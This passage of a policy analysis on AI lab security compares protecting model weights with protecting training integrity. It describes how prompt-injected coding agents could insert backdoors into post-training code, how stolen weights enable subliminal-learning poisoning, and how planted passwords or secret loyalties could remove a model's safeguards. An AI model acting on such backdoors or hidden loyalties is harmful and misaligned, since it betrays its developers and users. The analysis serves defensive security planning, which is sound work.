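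A hijacked agent could have a similar effect inside a company. Dziemian and colleagues describe one kind of attack in which a coding agent asked to fix a bug instead inserts a backdoor into the software. Their test environments included copies of TRL and veRL, two packages for post-training language models. If a developer's agents prepare training data or write the code that filters it, a successful prompt injection could let an outsider do what would otherwise take an insider. The attack would start with text on a web page, like ordinary poisoning, but the attacker would not have to get hundreds of documents through the filters.

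Stolen weights would also help a poisoner, so a theft could lead to a compromised model months later. Subliminal learning works most reliably when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a starting point. An outsider normally can't arrange this for a closed model, but a thief could give the stolen copy a hidden trait, have it write a useful-looking dataset and try to get the developer to train on it. Testing the attack on the copy first would remove much of the guesswork.

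Poisoning can make other attacks easier. An insider with a planted password that removes a model's safeguards could use the model to look for weaknesses in the company's systems, including those that protect the weights.

### Dividing a security budget between confidentiality and integrity

IAPS argues that integrity gets too little attention. Companies already have a strong reason to protect availability, because outages lose them money and customers. For confidentiality, RAND's framework maps the threats and defines levels of security, but IAPS knows of no equivalent for integrity.

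This is a good argument for spending more on integrity, but a weak one for taking the money from weight security, given how poorly companies have kept their commitments there. A developer should ideally compare measures by how much harm each one prevents for its price:

value of a measure = (reduction in the chance of an attack × harm from the attack) ÷ cost of the measure

Nobody has reliable numbers for this, but measures that protect both confidentiality and integrity should come first, because they would be worthwhile under almost any plausible estimate. Limiting access to the training systems reduces the number of people who can copy the weights or alter the data. Isolating systems and keeping logs that nobody can secretly edit also help protect both.

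Measures that protect only integrity but cost relatively little come next, such as hashes of model weights and permanent records of where training data came from. Encryption can't replace them, because it can keep a thief from reading a saved model but doesn't undo poisoning that happened before the company encrypted the model.

After that, a developer has to choose between expensive measures, and the evidence favours those aimed at insiders and post-training data. A few people can change that data with predictable results, and checking it takes far less work than checking the web. IAPS adds that not all post-training data is private. If a company trains on users' ratings, strangers could try to shift the model's behaviour by rating bad answers highly, so this data needs checking too. Near-perfect filters for pretraining data would be harder to justify at present, since outsiders have better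 ways to get most of what they want.

How long the harm lasts could change this ranking. A stolen model loses some of its value as open-weight models catch up, which takes less than a year on AISI's cyber tests, whereas a secret loyalty that a model passes to its successors might stay useful to the attacker indefinitely. Developers should therefore spend a growing share of their security budget on protecting integrity as models do more of the work of building new models. But if a lead of a few months could decide something important, such as a military contest, theft would remain just as serious.

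A company that only uses AI agents can't inspect the training data, so its money is better spent on limiting what its agents can reach and on keeping its other software secure.

Some of the work is too large for any one company. IAPS recommends that the US government set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats. It would be especially useful against poisoning because developers use the same public data. A company that finds poisoned data in its copy could warn the others before they train on it.
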